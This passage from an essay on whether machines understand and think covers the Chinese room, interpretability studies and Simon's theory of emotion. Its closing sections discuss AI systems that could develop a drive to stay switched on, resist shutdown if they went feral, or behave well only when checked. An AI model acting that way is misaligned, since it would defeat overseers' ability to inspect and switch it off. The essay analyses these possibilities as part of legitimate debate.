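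He puts the limit at ten million statements in a lifetime. If each is associated with a hundred others, there are a billion associations. To store an association by meaning, a brain has to identify one statement out of ten million, which takes about 24 bits. The total is 2.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, about a twenty-thousandth of the lower figure from the synapse count.

With a hundred wordings for each statement, there would be 10<sup>13</sup> associations, each leading to one of a billion wordings. At 30 bits each, the associations would take 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, more than half of the lower figure. With a thousand wordings per statement, they would take about seven times the highest figure. So a brain might just be able to store associations by wording if Good's guess is right, but not if it is ten times too low.

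Good also tried to define what the brain or machine would be storing. He thought of a statement's meaning, for a particular listener, as its effect on what the listener thinks next. Suppose someone is on the way to buy bread. If a neighbour says the baker's is shut, there is a 40 per cent chance that the listener's next thought will be of another shop. If the neighbour says it is open, the chance is 5 per cent. The first chance is eight times the second, and the base-two logarithm of this ratio, 3, is one small part of what "the baker's is shut" means to this listener. The full meaning consists of the corresponding numbers for every possible next thought, in every state of mind.

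Good compared a statement with its opposite. He also considered comparing the first chance with the chance when the neighbour says nothing, but a listener who was already sure that the baker's was shut would then get a ratio of about one, as if the statement had no meaning. By his definition, two wordings have the same meaning if they have the same effects.

### Whether a short program is enough

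Saving space can't be enough for understanding. A file-compression program shortens a text by finding repeated strings of letters, and nobody thinks it understands the text. The saving Good describes comes from grouping statements by what follows from them, which looks much more like understanding.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that intelligence must avoid explosive growth in the number of possibilities to search. This could be added to the definition Block attacked, making intelligence the capacity to answer sensibly without an explosive search. Block replied with another imaginary machine, which calculates the movement of every particle in a person's body. It would type whatever the person would have typed, and a longer conversation would only require solving the same equations more times. Block thought this machine would not be intelligent, because it would be calculating the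 movements of particles to imitate someone doing philosophy.

This example is much less persuasive than the first. Nobody wrote the particle machine's answers in advance, and its calculations reproduce every process in the person's brain. If understanding depends on inner organisation, the simulation has that organisation, though the level of detail makes it hard to see. Block offered his verdict as an opinion and acknowledged that defending it would take some discussion.

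Daniel Bobrow's 1965 program, which Minsky discussed, is a real example that falls between the table and full understanding. It solved algebra problems written in ordinary English. In one, Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father, Bill's father will be three times as old as Bill in two years, and the three ages add up to 92. Bill is 8, his father 28 and the uncle 56. The equations are easy to solve, and most of the difficulty for students is setting them up.

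The program did this with a few hundred facts about words. It relied on the assumption that "is" usually means "equals", and it treated "age" as a number without connecting it with time. It had no information about what an uncle is. If the problem had contained one equation fewer, the program would have treated "Bill's father's uncle" and "Bill's father" as the same person, because the phrases are so similar.

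Minsky didn't think there was a sharp line between such tricks and understanding, and he asked whether several hundred thousand of them might be enough. But he thought they had to be connected. A child can recognise three things by counting them, matching them with another three, seeing a group of two and one more, or noticing that a square has a corner missing. If one method fails, the child can try another and perhaps work out why the first failed. Minsky held that if something has only one meaning for a person, it hardly has a meaning at all, because the person gets stuck when that meaning doesn't work.

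By this standard, someone who knows only Levesque's short book can add but understands very little about numbers. The book doesn't connect the symbol "5" with five apples, or with being one more than four. Adding more rules and connecting them would bring its reader closer to an ordinary understanding of numbers, and the extra memory needed would be tiny compared with the table.

### The Chinese room

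John Searle argued that no number of rules would be enough for understanding. In an argument first published in 1980, he imagines himself, unable to read Chinese, in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions. He looks them up by shape, follows the rules and passes other symbols back. The rules are so good that his answers could have come from a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) sets out the argument as premises, which are given below in plainer words.

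1. A computer program is a set of rules for handling symbols, and the rules take no account of what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something.
3. Handling symbols by rules is not enough in itself to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough in itself to produce a mind.

Searle objected to the idea that the right program would produce a mind whatever it ran on, which is the first premise of the sufficiency claim. He accepted that machines can think, since he considered people to be biological machines, and he left open whether engineers could make a thinking machine from other materials. In his view, a brain produces thought through its particular chemistry, just as it produces some kinds of thirst when the hormone angiotensin II acts on cells in the hypothalamus. A computer can simulate digestion in every detail without digesting any food, and he thought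 it could likewise simulate thinking without actually thinking.

But some simulations do reproduce what they simulate. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add numbers. The disagreement is about whether understanding is more like calculation or, as Searle's pizza example assumes, more like digestion, whose product is a physical substance.

In the same issue of *Scientific American*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to the third premise in *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990). They agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but pointed out that the third premise is nearly the same as the conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise too. The room makes the premise seem obvious, but they gave that appearance little weight.

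Their example was another room, this time dark, in which a man waves a magnet. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested, correctly, that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic might have objected that the moving magnet produces such waves but no light. The man is producing waves of the same kind as light, but he would have to wave the magnet about 10<sup>15</sup> times faster for anyone to see them. Likewise, symbols and rules might be able to produce understanding even though we can't see any in a man slowly shuffling symbols, but the example doesn't show that they can. Maxwell's theory had to be supported by a detailed match between the behaviour of light and that of electromagnetic waves, and a theory of understanding would need similar support.

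### From the room to the gym

The Churchlands did not expect much from conventional symbol-handling programs, which had done badly at tasks that brains do quickly. They had more hope for machines organised like a brain, which sends signals along millions of paths at once and has many connections from later stages back to earlier ones. The rule-book argument describes one man following instructions one at a time, so they thought it didn't apply to networks of this kind.

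Searle replied with what he called the Chinese gym, which replaces the one man with many, none of whom knows Chinese. Each does the job of one unit in a neural network, passing signals to others, and together they produce correct answers in Chinese. Searle said that nobody in the gym understands Chinese, and that the gym as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean.

Searle also argued from the equivalence of serial and parallel machines. One man could do all the Chinese gym's calculations by himself, given enough time. If he wouldn't understand Chinese just by doing them, then the gym wouldn't either. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that running the same calculations in parallel adds understanding. It doesn't answer someone who thinks the single man's calculations would also produce understanding, though not in him.

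According to Searle, the Churchlands replied that a big enough gym might have mental features that none of its members had, just as a brain has mental features that its nerve cells lack. An actual gym is misleadingly small, because one person for each nerve cell would mean 86 billion people, about ten times the world's population. Searle accepted that such features might emerge, but denied that computation would produce them.

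The philosopher Jack Copeland argues in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* that both versions of the Chinese room argument Searle directed against neural networks are fallacious. It certainly doesn't follow from the fact that no one in the gym understands Chinese that the gym as a whole doesn't. No nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, yet the speaker does. Searle also says that the whole gym couldn't learn the meanings of Chinese words, but that is the point in dispute.

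The same gap exists in the original room, since the man is only one part of it. Searle answers by having him memorise the rule book and work in his head. The man is then the whole system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

Levesque replies that whether the man learns Chinese by memorising the book depends on what the book contains. If it told him to translate each question into English with a dictionary and grammar, think of an answer and translate it back, he would learn Chinese by memorising it. If it were a table of answers, it would be far too large to exist. Searle needs a book that is short enough to memorise and works for any conversation without teaching the man Chinese. Levesque's work on addition suggests that there may be no such book.

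However, Levesque accepts that a person could follow the short addition book without realising that the symbols stand for numbers. Such a person would know how to add without knowing that they were adding. Searle could say that this was his point, since the man in the room might become able to answer questions about dogs without ever knowing that they were about dogs. Levesque makes a good case that a machine with brain-scale memory would need a real ability in order to converse, but not that it would know what it was talking about.

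One common suggestion is to connect the machine's words to the things they refer to by putting it in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle rejects this too, arguing that the camera would only send the man more symbols. But a brain also receives the world as unlabeled electrical signals. Minsky thought this made people's contact with reality quite remote, and that our senses and movements keep our ideas close enough to the world to stop us walking into walls. If that is enough for a person's words to be about things, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough for a robot's, unless meaning requires conscious experience.

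### What trained networks store

Searle thinks that no calculation is enough for understanding, so no experiment on a network's calculations could satisfy him. But experiments can show whether a trained network has something like Levesque's huge table or something like his short procedure.

An early example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues. They trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Their clock had 113 positions, so there were 12,769 possible questions, and the network saw the answers to about 30 per cent of them. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest, as a memorised table would. After much more training, it began to answer the others correctly.

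Nanda and colleagues then worked out how it did this. The network had learned to represent each number as an angle, and it combined the two angles to find the answer, like turning the hand of a clock. A full table would have taken only about 90,000 bits, so a shortage of memory probably did not lead the network to a rule. The training method also kept pushing the network's parameters towards zero, which penalised memorised answers more than the rule. In this small example, pressure to economise replaced separate answers with a general method, as Good expected. The evidence concerns the inner organisation of a network that could do only this one kind of sum.

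A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer. The other found the last digit using what amounted to a small lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

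The model's method is closer to the one in Levesque's short book than to the huge table, because it breaks the problem into parts and combines the results, but it is not the same as either. The part of the model that handled 6 and 9 was also active in quite different settings, such as working out the year a journal volume appeared. By Levesque's standard, that reuse is a reason to say the model is adding.

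When someone asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the usual school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. Minsky would want the two to be connected, so that the explanation could help when the method failed. The researchers reported, however, that the tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

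A network can also make excellent predictions without finding the rule a scientist would look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits from millions of simulated solar systems. It learned to predict a planet's next positions almost perfectly. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them.

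To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The formula made no physical sense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned many rules of thumb for predicting orbits rather than a single law.

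The network arguably understood something about orbits, as Johannes Kepler surely did when he described the planets' orbits accurately before anyone knew the law of gravity. Its training rewarded it only for predicting positions, which didn't require knowing about forces. But rules for continuing orbits, unlike Newton's law, don't apply to falling apples or the tides. The network had compressed its data in a way that worked for one task but carried over poorly to another.

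The last experiment concerns behaviour. Teachers often ask students to define a term, because a student who can define it can usually use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether this is also true of language models. They call the ability to define a term without being able to use it "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

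Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to apply a concept it had defined correctly. On a scale where 0 means no failures and 1 means no better than chance, the failure score was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. One model correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but filled in a missing line with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

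A person who can explain the scheme and hear that a line breaks it would normally write a different line. The models could define the scheme correctly and had some ability to judge examples, but this knowledge did not reliably guide what they wrote. They could deal with poems they had never seen, so their knowledge was more than a table of answers, but it lacked some of the connections that Minsky thought meaning depended on.

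These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may well fail less often. The test would still be useful, because a model can't pass it just by defining a concept well.

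## How machine thinking could differ from human thinking

One of the language models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested could explain a rhyme scheme, but then wrote a line that broke it, and could recognize that the line did so. Few people combine abilities in that way. But this odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses is not enough to show that the model has a different kind of intelligence from ours.

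Machine thinking differs from human thinking in degree if the machine could close the gap with more of something it already has, such as speed, memory or practice. It differs in kind if the machine would have to be organised in another way. For example, a chess program that loses because it searches too slowly needs a faster processor. But if the program keeps playing when the building is on fire, it needs a way to notice things other than chess, which more speed would not provide.

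### The space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman (1984) proposed a space of minds, from animals to AI, that differ in their skills and in the designs behind those skills. He argued against looking for a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind", he wrote (quoted in Ball, 2022, *The Book of Minds*), pointing partly to how much human adults differ from one another.

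When minds differ along many dimensions, it may be impossible to say which of two is more intelligent. A dog is much better than its owner at telling smells apart but much worse at planning ahead. We can compare them on either ability, but there is no obvious way to combine the results into one score.

In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) describes a space that includes extraterrestrial minds, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that engineers could build. He also asks how consciousness is distributed through that space. The question makes sense only if a mind might have a great deal of intelligence and little consciousness, or the reverse.

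*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many possible minds. But these minds need not differ much from one another. A program that stores one extra telephone number is a different program, so the infinity could consist of small variations on a single kind of mind. Searle would also reject the premise, since he denies that running a program is enough to produce a mind.

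Sloman later distinguished the space of designs from the space of requirements that a design has to meet. Many designs can succeed, as the variety of animals shows, and comparing two of them usually shows trade-offs, with neither better overall. He expected both spaces to contain sharp breaks as well as gradual changes. These breaks are the natural place to look for differences in kind. For example, memory can increase gradually, but a program either can or can't set a task aside halfway through.

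### Ruelle's argument from hardware

In *Post-Human Mathematics*, the mathematical physicist David Ruelle (2013) argued that if a computer ever thinks, it will probably do so very differently from a person, because its hardware is different. He drew on John von Neumann's comparison in *The Computer and the Brain*. The brain is slow, makes mistakes, has limited memory and is highly parallel, while computers are fast and reliable, have large memories and are usually not very parallel.

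Ruelle compared the development of artificial thought with the history of chemistry. Chemists once suspected that the compounds in living things contained a vital force, because nobody could make them from lifeless materials. Friedrich Wöhler made urea in 1828, and chemists have since made so many others that there seems to be no limit to what they can make. They generally use methods quite unlike those of living things, and Ruelle expected artificial thought to differ from human thought in the same way. But the comparison also weakens his case, because urea made in a flask is the same substance as urea made in the body, which shows that different processes can have the same product.

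His contrast weakens when the computer is a parallel machine, as the computers that run language models are. Reliability also matters less than it seems to, because a model can give wrong answers even though the processors running it hardly ever make a mistake in arithmetic. The remaining differences are speed and memory. A person can keep about seven digits in mind and a computer can keep billions, which is a difference of degree.

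Hardware alone cannot determine how a machine thinks, since a serial machine can imitate a parallel one step by step. But hardware does affect which methods are practical, and Ruelle's account of mathematics shows how this might influence a machine's ideas.

Human mathematicians use definitions to keep each unit of their writing to a few lines, whereas a computer could handle a unit of 100,000 pages. Suppose that each definition in a series uses the previous one twice, so that it is twice as long when written out in basic symbols. If the series starts from a single symbol, the eighth definition takes 256 symbols, or several lines. At 2,000 symbols to a page, the twenty-eighth is the first that would not fit in the computer's 100,000 pages. The computer could therefore work without the definitions between these two, which a person would need.

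A machine might therefore never form some of the concepts that people need, just as a network with room to memorise every answer is less likely to learn a rule. But because the series keeps doubling, the machine would eventually need definitions too. The difference is still one of degree, although people would find the machine's proofs hard to read.

Ruelle described mathematics as a succession of guesses and routine checks. Theoretical ideas guide the guesses, and some of these ideas are as vague as an analogy between two fields. A machine that developed its own ideas might prove a theorem that people understand, using a proof they can't follow. It might even prove a theorem that people can't understand, and they would know it was important only because it settled questions they did understand. In the extreme case, people would find no structure in the machine's thinking, like a chimpanzee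 watching a scientist read a book on Galois theory, a branch of advanced algebra.

Ruelle presented this as a possibility and gave a reason it might not happen. As a matter of logic, some short theorems have extremely long proofs, for machines as well as people. To avoid repeating long proofs, both have to build on earlier results, and this gives mathematics some of its structure. He left open how much of the rest of that structure comes from the human brain.

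People also vary more than a contrast between "the brain" and "the computer" suggests. Ruelle mentions that the complete works of Bernhard Riemann fill one slim volume, while those of Alexander Grothendieck run to many thousands of pages. He took such differences as a sign that even the greatest mathematicians are not close to a common limit. Given this variation, a machine would count as another kind of mathematician only if it differed from both men more than they differed from each other.

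Mordecki writes that language models now prove mathematicians' theorems, and that mathematicians seem to have been reduced to "reading and digesting" what the models produce. If they can digest it, it isn't the impenetrable mathematics that Ruelle described. This may be because the models learned human definitions from human texts. Mordecki doesn't think the models can yet produce new theories or essentially new problems, though he suspects they eventually will. A machine's own theoretical ideas would matter most in that work, so the more radical part of Ruelle's prediction remains untested.

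### Neisser's three points

Neisser looked for the difference in the history and purposes of human thinking. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology*, he had worked with Oliver Selfridge on Pandemonium, a parallel model of how a computer could recognise patterns. In *The Imitation of Man by Machine* (1963), he wrote that anyone who expects machines to think as people do has misunderstood human thought. Simon quotes the three connected features that Neisser found missing from computer programs.

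1. Human thinking always takes place in a cumulative process of growth, and contributes to it.
2. It begins in close association with emotions and feelings, and never entirely loses that association.
3. Almost everything people do, including thinking, serves many motives at once.

A girl learning to read on her father's lap, for example, wants to know what happens to the bear in the story. She also wants to be praised, to stay up late and to read as well as her brother. What she learns will make the next book easier, and she may associate reading with the pleasure of that evening for the rest of her life.

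Growth, emotion and mixed motives depend on how a mind is organised, so they are more likely than speed or memory to make machine thinking different in kind. But Neisser's claim covered only programs that existed or that people were then considering, so it doesn't show that no program could have these features. It was also a little too strong even for 1963, because Samuel's checkers program carried what it learned in one game into the next, which was growth, although limited to 16 weights.

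### Simon's reply

Simon agreed with Neisser that development played a small part in the programs of the day and emotion almost none, and that most had a single overriding goal. But he thought that even a system that did one thing at a time could have many motives and something that served the function of emotion. Although he was writing about human psychology rather than the future of computers, he described these mechanisms as parts of a program, so a machine could have them too.

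A single-minded program for walking to the 1400 block of a street uses one smaller program to walk the length of a block and another to cross an intersection, repeating them until it arrives. The program for walking a block is made up of steps with the left foot and the right. Every step serves the goal of reaching the 1400 block. A person on the same walk has other goals too, and might stop to eat or jump out of the way of a car.

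Any program like this needs a rule for when to stop working on a goal, so that no single goal can occupy it for ever. Simon listed four such rules. Someone shopping for a birthday present might stop when they find exactly the right thing, or when they find something good enough, which Simon called *satisficing*. They might also run out of patience after an hour and buy the best thing they had seen, or try every shop they could think of and go home discouraged.

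Other goals can meanwhile wait in a queue. Someone who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish the letter and then eat. A queue can handle any number of needs if together they take up only a small part of the available time and each arises well before it becomes dangerous. A fixed timetable can also handle needs that return regularly, such as sleep.

A single goal can also have several requirements. Simon's example was a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats legally obtained, properly cooked roast beef with a knife and fork. In judging the meal's success, Simon saw no need to treat satisfying hunger as the real goal and the rest as extras. Chess programs already chose moves by several standards at once, such as protecting pieces and controlling the centre. He concluded that programs seemed single-minded largely because their designers had given them such simple standards. If so,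 human and machine motives differ only in degree.

### Interrupts, hunger and thirst

Queues are too slow for emergencies, so Simon added an *interrupt*. Some process must watch for urgent events more or less continuously while the main task goes on, and it must be able to set that task aside when one happens.

He applied this to hunger and thirst. Each drive has a level that rises with the hours since the person last ate or drank. The level rises faster for whichever of food or water the body can store less of. When it passes a threshold, the need becomes urgent and interrupts whatever the person is doing.

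Simon gave no figures, so this example uses invented ones. Thirst rises by three points an hour and hunger by two. Each need joins the queue at 12 points and becomes urgent at 24. A woman has breakfast at eight and starts an eight-hour task at nine.

| Time | Thirst | Hunger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | 0 | 0 | She eats and drinks |
| 12.00 | 12 | 8 | Thirst joins the queue |
| 14.00 | 18 | 12 | Hunger joins the queue |
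| 16.00 | 24 | 16 | Thirst becomes urgent and interrupts her work |
| 16.10 | 0 | 16 | She has had a drink and goes back to work |
| 17.10 | 3 | 18 | She finishes, and eats because hunger is next in the queue |

Hunger never interrupts her, because she finishes work nearly three hours before her hunger would have reached 24. If she had finished at one o'clock, thirst wouldn't have interrupted her either.

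The right threshold depends on how long it takes to find water. Suppose thirst becomes dangerous at 36 points. A threshold of 24 leaves her four hours to find a drink, which is plenty in an office. In a desert where the search takes five hours, her thirst would rise by 15 points, so the threshold would have to be 21 or lower.

A laptop's battery warning works in the same way. When the charge falls to a certain level, a message interrupts the user while there is still enough left to find a charger. Engineers can clearly build this part of Simon's theory into a machine.

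### Emotion as interruption

Simon identified emotion with the interrupt mechanism. A sudden loud noise replaces a person's current goals with new ones, rouses the body and produces a feeling. He thought the change in the brain caused the bodily arousal, not the reverse. Animals still show normal emotional behaviour after surgeons cut many of the connections between the brain and the nerves that rouse the body. A memory can have the same effect as a noise, as when someone suddenly thinks they have left the oven on. If the interruptions keep coming, they also interrupt the person's response to them, and behaviour becomes disorganised.

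This explains why emotion usually fades with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist can ride and talk calmly. It also explains why other people arouse so much emotion, since they are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings. A salesman finds customers less stressful once he can predict their reactions.

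The theory is less informative about how emotion changes over a lifetime. As people grow up, they learn to notice more social signals, which should interrupt them more often, but they also learn to anticipate those signals, which should have the opposite effect. Simon admitted that his theory doesn't predict which effect is stronger. He added only the common observation that emotion in social life seems to grow through adolescence and then decline.

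Interruptions also affect what people and animals learn. In Simon's theory, motives influence learning by directing attention. A hungry rat that is shocked in a maze can learn where it happened, even though this doesn't help it find food. Simon predicted that a much hungrier rat would be harder to distract and would therefore learn less about the shock.

Simon proposed a mechanism for each of the ways that needs and emotions would have to affect thinking if a machine without them is to think differently from us. They would have to influence what a thinker notices, what it remembers and when it stops looking. His theory therefore supports the premise that needs and emotions shape human thinking, but it casts doubt on the premise that a machine would have to lack them.

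### Growth and feeling

Simon left growth for another paper. He largely ignored how emotion feels, and assumed that the feeling comes from the body's arousal. He acknowledged that his theory probably didn't cover the intense emotion people can feel while listening to music, where the arousal doesn't come from an interruption.

Interrupts are also too common to be emotions in themselves. A computer breaks off what it is doing whenever someone presses a key, and nobody thinks it is startled. Simon could answer that human interrupts set off much more elaborate responses, such as the one he mentions in a trained soldier who hears aircraft approach. But even if a computer responded just as elaborately, we still wouldn't know whether it was afraid.

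Neisser had also written that thinking *begins* in emotion. In Simon's theory, motives select the goals, but emotion interrupts thinking that is already under way. This fits fear better than love or curiosity. A mathematician can spend ten years on a problem because she finds it beautiful, without that feeling interrupting her thinking. Simon's answer to Neisser is therefore much more convincing on mixed motives than on emotion.

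### Learning from text

Current language models go through something like growth, but they take in far more language than a child does. By Mordecki's figures, a large model trains on 10,000 to 100,000 times as many tokens as a person meets words by adulthood. At the rate of their first eighteen years, a person would need 180,000 to 1.8 million years to meet that many words. Mordecki calls his comparisons crude, and a token is usually a little shorter than a word, but even if the figures were ten times too high, the model would still train on at least 1,000 times as many tokens as a person meets words.

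Training also uses much more energy than a brain does. Mordecki says it draws megawatts for months. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so in eighteen years it uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours, which a one-megawatt computer uses in a little over three hours.

Giving a model more text can't close the gap in learning, because the gap is that the model needs so much more text than a child does. The child may have a better method of learning, in which case the model's learning is organised differently from ours. Or the child's wider experience of the world may make up the difference, in which case a model with the same experience might learn as quickly. We can't tell from the word counts which explanation is right.

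Neisser's point was that a person's thinking results from growth and contributes to further growth. A language model's thinking also results from growth, since training shapes it a little at a time. But the model's parameters usually don't change while people use it. It can work on a problem for an hour and be no better prepared for the same problem the next day, unless other software has saved its notes.

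Reinforcement learning is an exception, because the model's own attempts at problems change its parameters. During that stage the model learns from its own thinking, as Samuel's program learned from playing. The separation between learning and use therefore comes largely from how developers run these models. A child has no such separation and keeps learning even when no one has planned a lesson.

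### Emotions and motives in language models

People wrote most of a language model's training text, often because they were angry, in love or trying to sell something. To predict such text, the model has to learn what frightened people say and what jealous people notice. Its knowledge of emotion is extensive but second-hand. If it writes that it is afraid, this may show only that it has learned when people write such things.

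A more demanding test, suggested by Simon's theory, is whether something in the system detects danger and changes the system's goals. A model that is booking a flight and reads that the airport has closed may drop the booking and look for a train, which is the kind of change an interrupt is meant to cause. But it can respond to the news only if the news appears in its input. Between replies, the model isn't monitoring anything, so other software has to do that. It also has no supply of food or water that runs down as it works, so it has no internal signal that grows stronger as thirst does.

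A model can have mixed motives, because developers train it to be correct, helpful and polite at the same time, and every reply has to meet all of these standards. But a person's motives can compete over much longer periods. Someone may stay in a dull job for years because it lets them live near their parents, and the conflict may affect what they think about on the way to work. A model that starts each conversation afresh has far less opportunity for such long conflicts.

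### Familiar concepts, unfamiliar methods

A machine that learns differently from a person can still form similar concepts. A Claude model connected "shark" with "whale" and "ocean", as a person might well do. We should expect this if the model learned its associations from human writing, but one example isn't enough to show how closely its concepts match ours in general.

A model can use its concepts in less familiar ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds numbers by two parallel routes, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. People sometimes do both too, but normally one after the other, and they can usually say what they did.

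Conant had expected machines to differ from people most in their ability to inspect their own thinking, but Haiku's account of its own short calculation was wrong. In this respect, Haiku was more like a person who recognises a friend but cannot describe the face.

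## Whether an intelligent machine would have drives of its own

Hunger and thirst can interrupt a person's work because people have bodies that need food and water, and because their ancestors survived by eating and drinking in time. A computer doesn't need food or water and didn't evolve, so any drives it has must come from elsewhere. They might come from its designers, from having a body to maintain, or from the human writing it learns from. Its other goals might also give it a drive to stay switched on, since a machine that stays on can usually get more done.

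### Goals from the designer

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published an article in *Science* about the consequences of automation. According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), Wiener thought machines had become effective and even dangerous because they now had "a certain degree of thinking and communication".

Samuel took the opposite view in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*), and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". For example, Samuel intended his checkers program to win. If it gave up one piece to take two, its aim of taking two was derived from his aim of winning.

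A programmer who specifies one goal may not foresee all the subsidiary goals that would help to achieve it, and staying switched on might be one of them.

Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Newell and Simon took the second view. Burck reported that they thought a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, and that genes program people at birth. If they were right and people still have wills, then being programmed doesn't show that a machine lacks one.

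Samuel also allowed a possible exception, telling Burck that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. He thought this very unlikely, and expected people's control over such a machine to grow with their understanding of it. The exception fits poorly with his argument that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, since adding more parts shouldn't change that. The result would depend instead on whether the builders understand what they have put in.

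The designers of a trained network often don't set its goals directly. Samuel did so in his checkers program, by giving pieces a positive weight. The developers of a language model instead choose a measure of success, and training strengthens whatever does well by that measure. Similarly, a school that rewards high marks may produce some pupils who love chemistry and others who are good at guessing what the examiner wants, and the marks alone won't show which is which. The machine's goals still come from the designer in one sense, but they may not be the goals the designer intended.

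Samuel (1981) returned to the subject in comments on Wiener's 1952 paper. Wiener had then been much less worried, partly because he thought computers were far less complex than brains. Samuel replied that the gap had narrowed greatly, but that Wiener had been right to see no danger from an independent will. He also observed that much of the brain's complexity comes from its need to grow, survive the loss of cells and look after a body, whereas the computer is "freed from these biological imperatives". He was explaining why a computer might need less complexity than a brain to do the same work, but the remark also suggests a reason to doubt that even complex machines would have drives.

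### The argument from evolution

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI systems can have intelligence without animal instincts because they did not evolve by natural selection. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and reproduced, so even the simplest animals have instincts that serve those ends. Intelligence evolved because it helped too, like horns or sharp claws. But it is only a means to a goal, they wrote, and like horns it does not create a drive to dominate.

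Zador and LeCun inferred from other intelligent animals that the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015). He accused people who predict that robots will seize power of projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and noted that few of them imagine an AI that can solve any problem but has no wish to rule anyone. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel applied the point to survival in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (Pagel, 2015). He wrote that self-interest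 belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers don't mind being switched off.

The elephants are good evidence that intelligence doesn't require a drive to dominate, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't require a drive to survive, because female elephants avoid death as carefully as males do. Evolution produced every intelligent animal we know of, so we can't learn from any animal what intelligence would be like without a history of selection.

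### Selection among machines

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that natural selection will shape AI systems. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines his argument, which uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Selection occurs when individuals differ, when some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and when offspring inherit those differences. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers make many different models, keep the successful ones and copy their features.

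Selection of this kind doesn't require a machine to want anything at first. Suppose a company runs a thousand programs, and ten of them have a fault that makes them impossible to delete. Every month the company deletes half of the others at random, then copies the remaining programs at random until it has a thousand again. The odds that a given program has the fault start at 1 to 99 and double each month. After seven months they are 128 to 99, so more than half of the programs have it.

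Boudry and Friederich reply that developers don't choose at random. They compare AI development with domestication, in which a breeder decides which animals reproduce and may prefer the docile ones. If the company in the example copied only programs that it could delete, the fault would never spread beyond the original ten. Developers also redesign systems from scratch and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas natural selection works mostly through small changes that parents pass to offspring. The more that intelligent planning directs the process, the less reason there is to expect selfishness, even in a fiercely competitive market.

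This answer works as long as the breeder can recognise the trait. A dog that bites is easy to identify, but a program that behaves well whenever someone is checking may pass every inspection, and the company would then copy it along with the others. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If very intelligent systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, selection could favour those that resisted being switched off, and this would be very dangerous.

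### Dreyfus on bodily needs

Evolution gave people their drives by giving them bodies with needs. The psychologist N. S. Sutherland called hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain "parochial", because he could imagine a complex system that behaved intelligently without them. Dreyfus quotes this view and rejects it, because he thinks bodily needs give people their sense of what they are doing, and so of which facts are relevant to it.

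One of his reasons comes from the physicist Satosi Watanabe, who argued that any two objects have the same number of properties in common. For example, with two swans and a duckling, if a property is any way of picking out some of the three birds, there are eight possible properties, including one that none of the birds has. The two swans share two of these, the one that only they have and the one that all three birds have. Each swan also shares two with the duckling. So if we only count shared properties, a swan is as similar to a duckling as it is to another swan. We see the swans as similar because some properties matter more to us than others.

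Watanabe thought that people's values decide which properties matter, and that a machine could have only objectives. Dreyfus thought this still missed the difference, which he saw as that between a machine checking its progress against a list of objectives at intervals and a person whose concerns shape everything they notice. He similarly objected to Simon's treatment of emotions as interrupts, because he thought emotions accompany thinking all the time instead of occasionally interrupting it.

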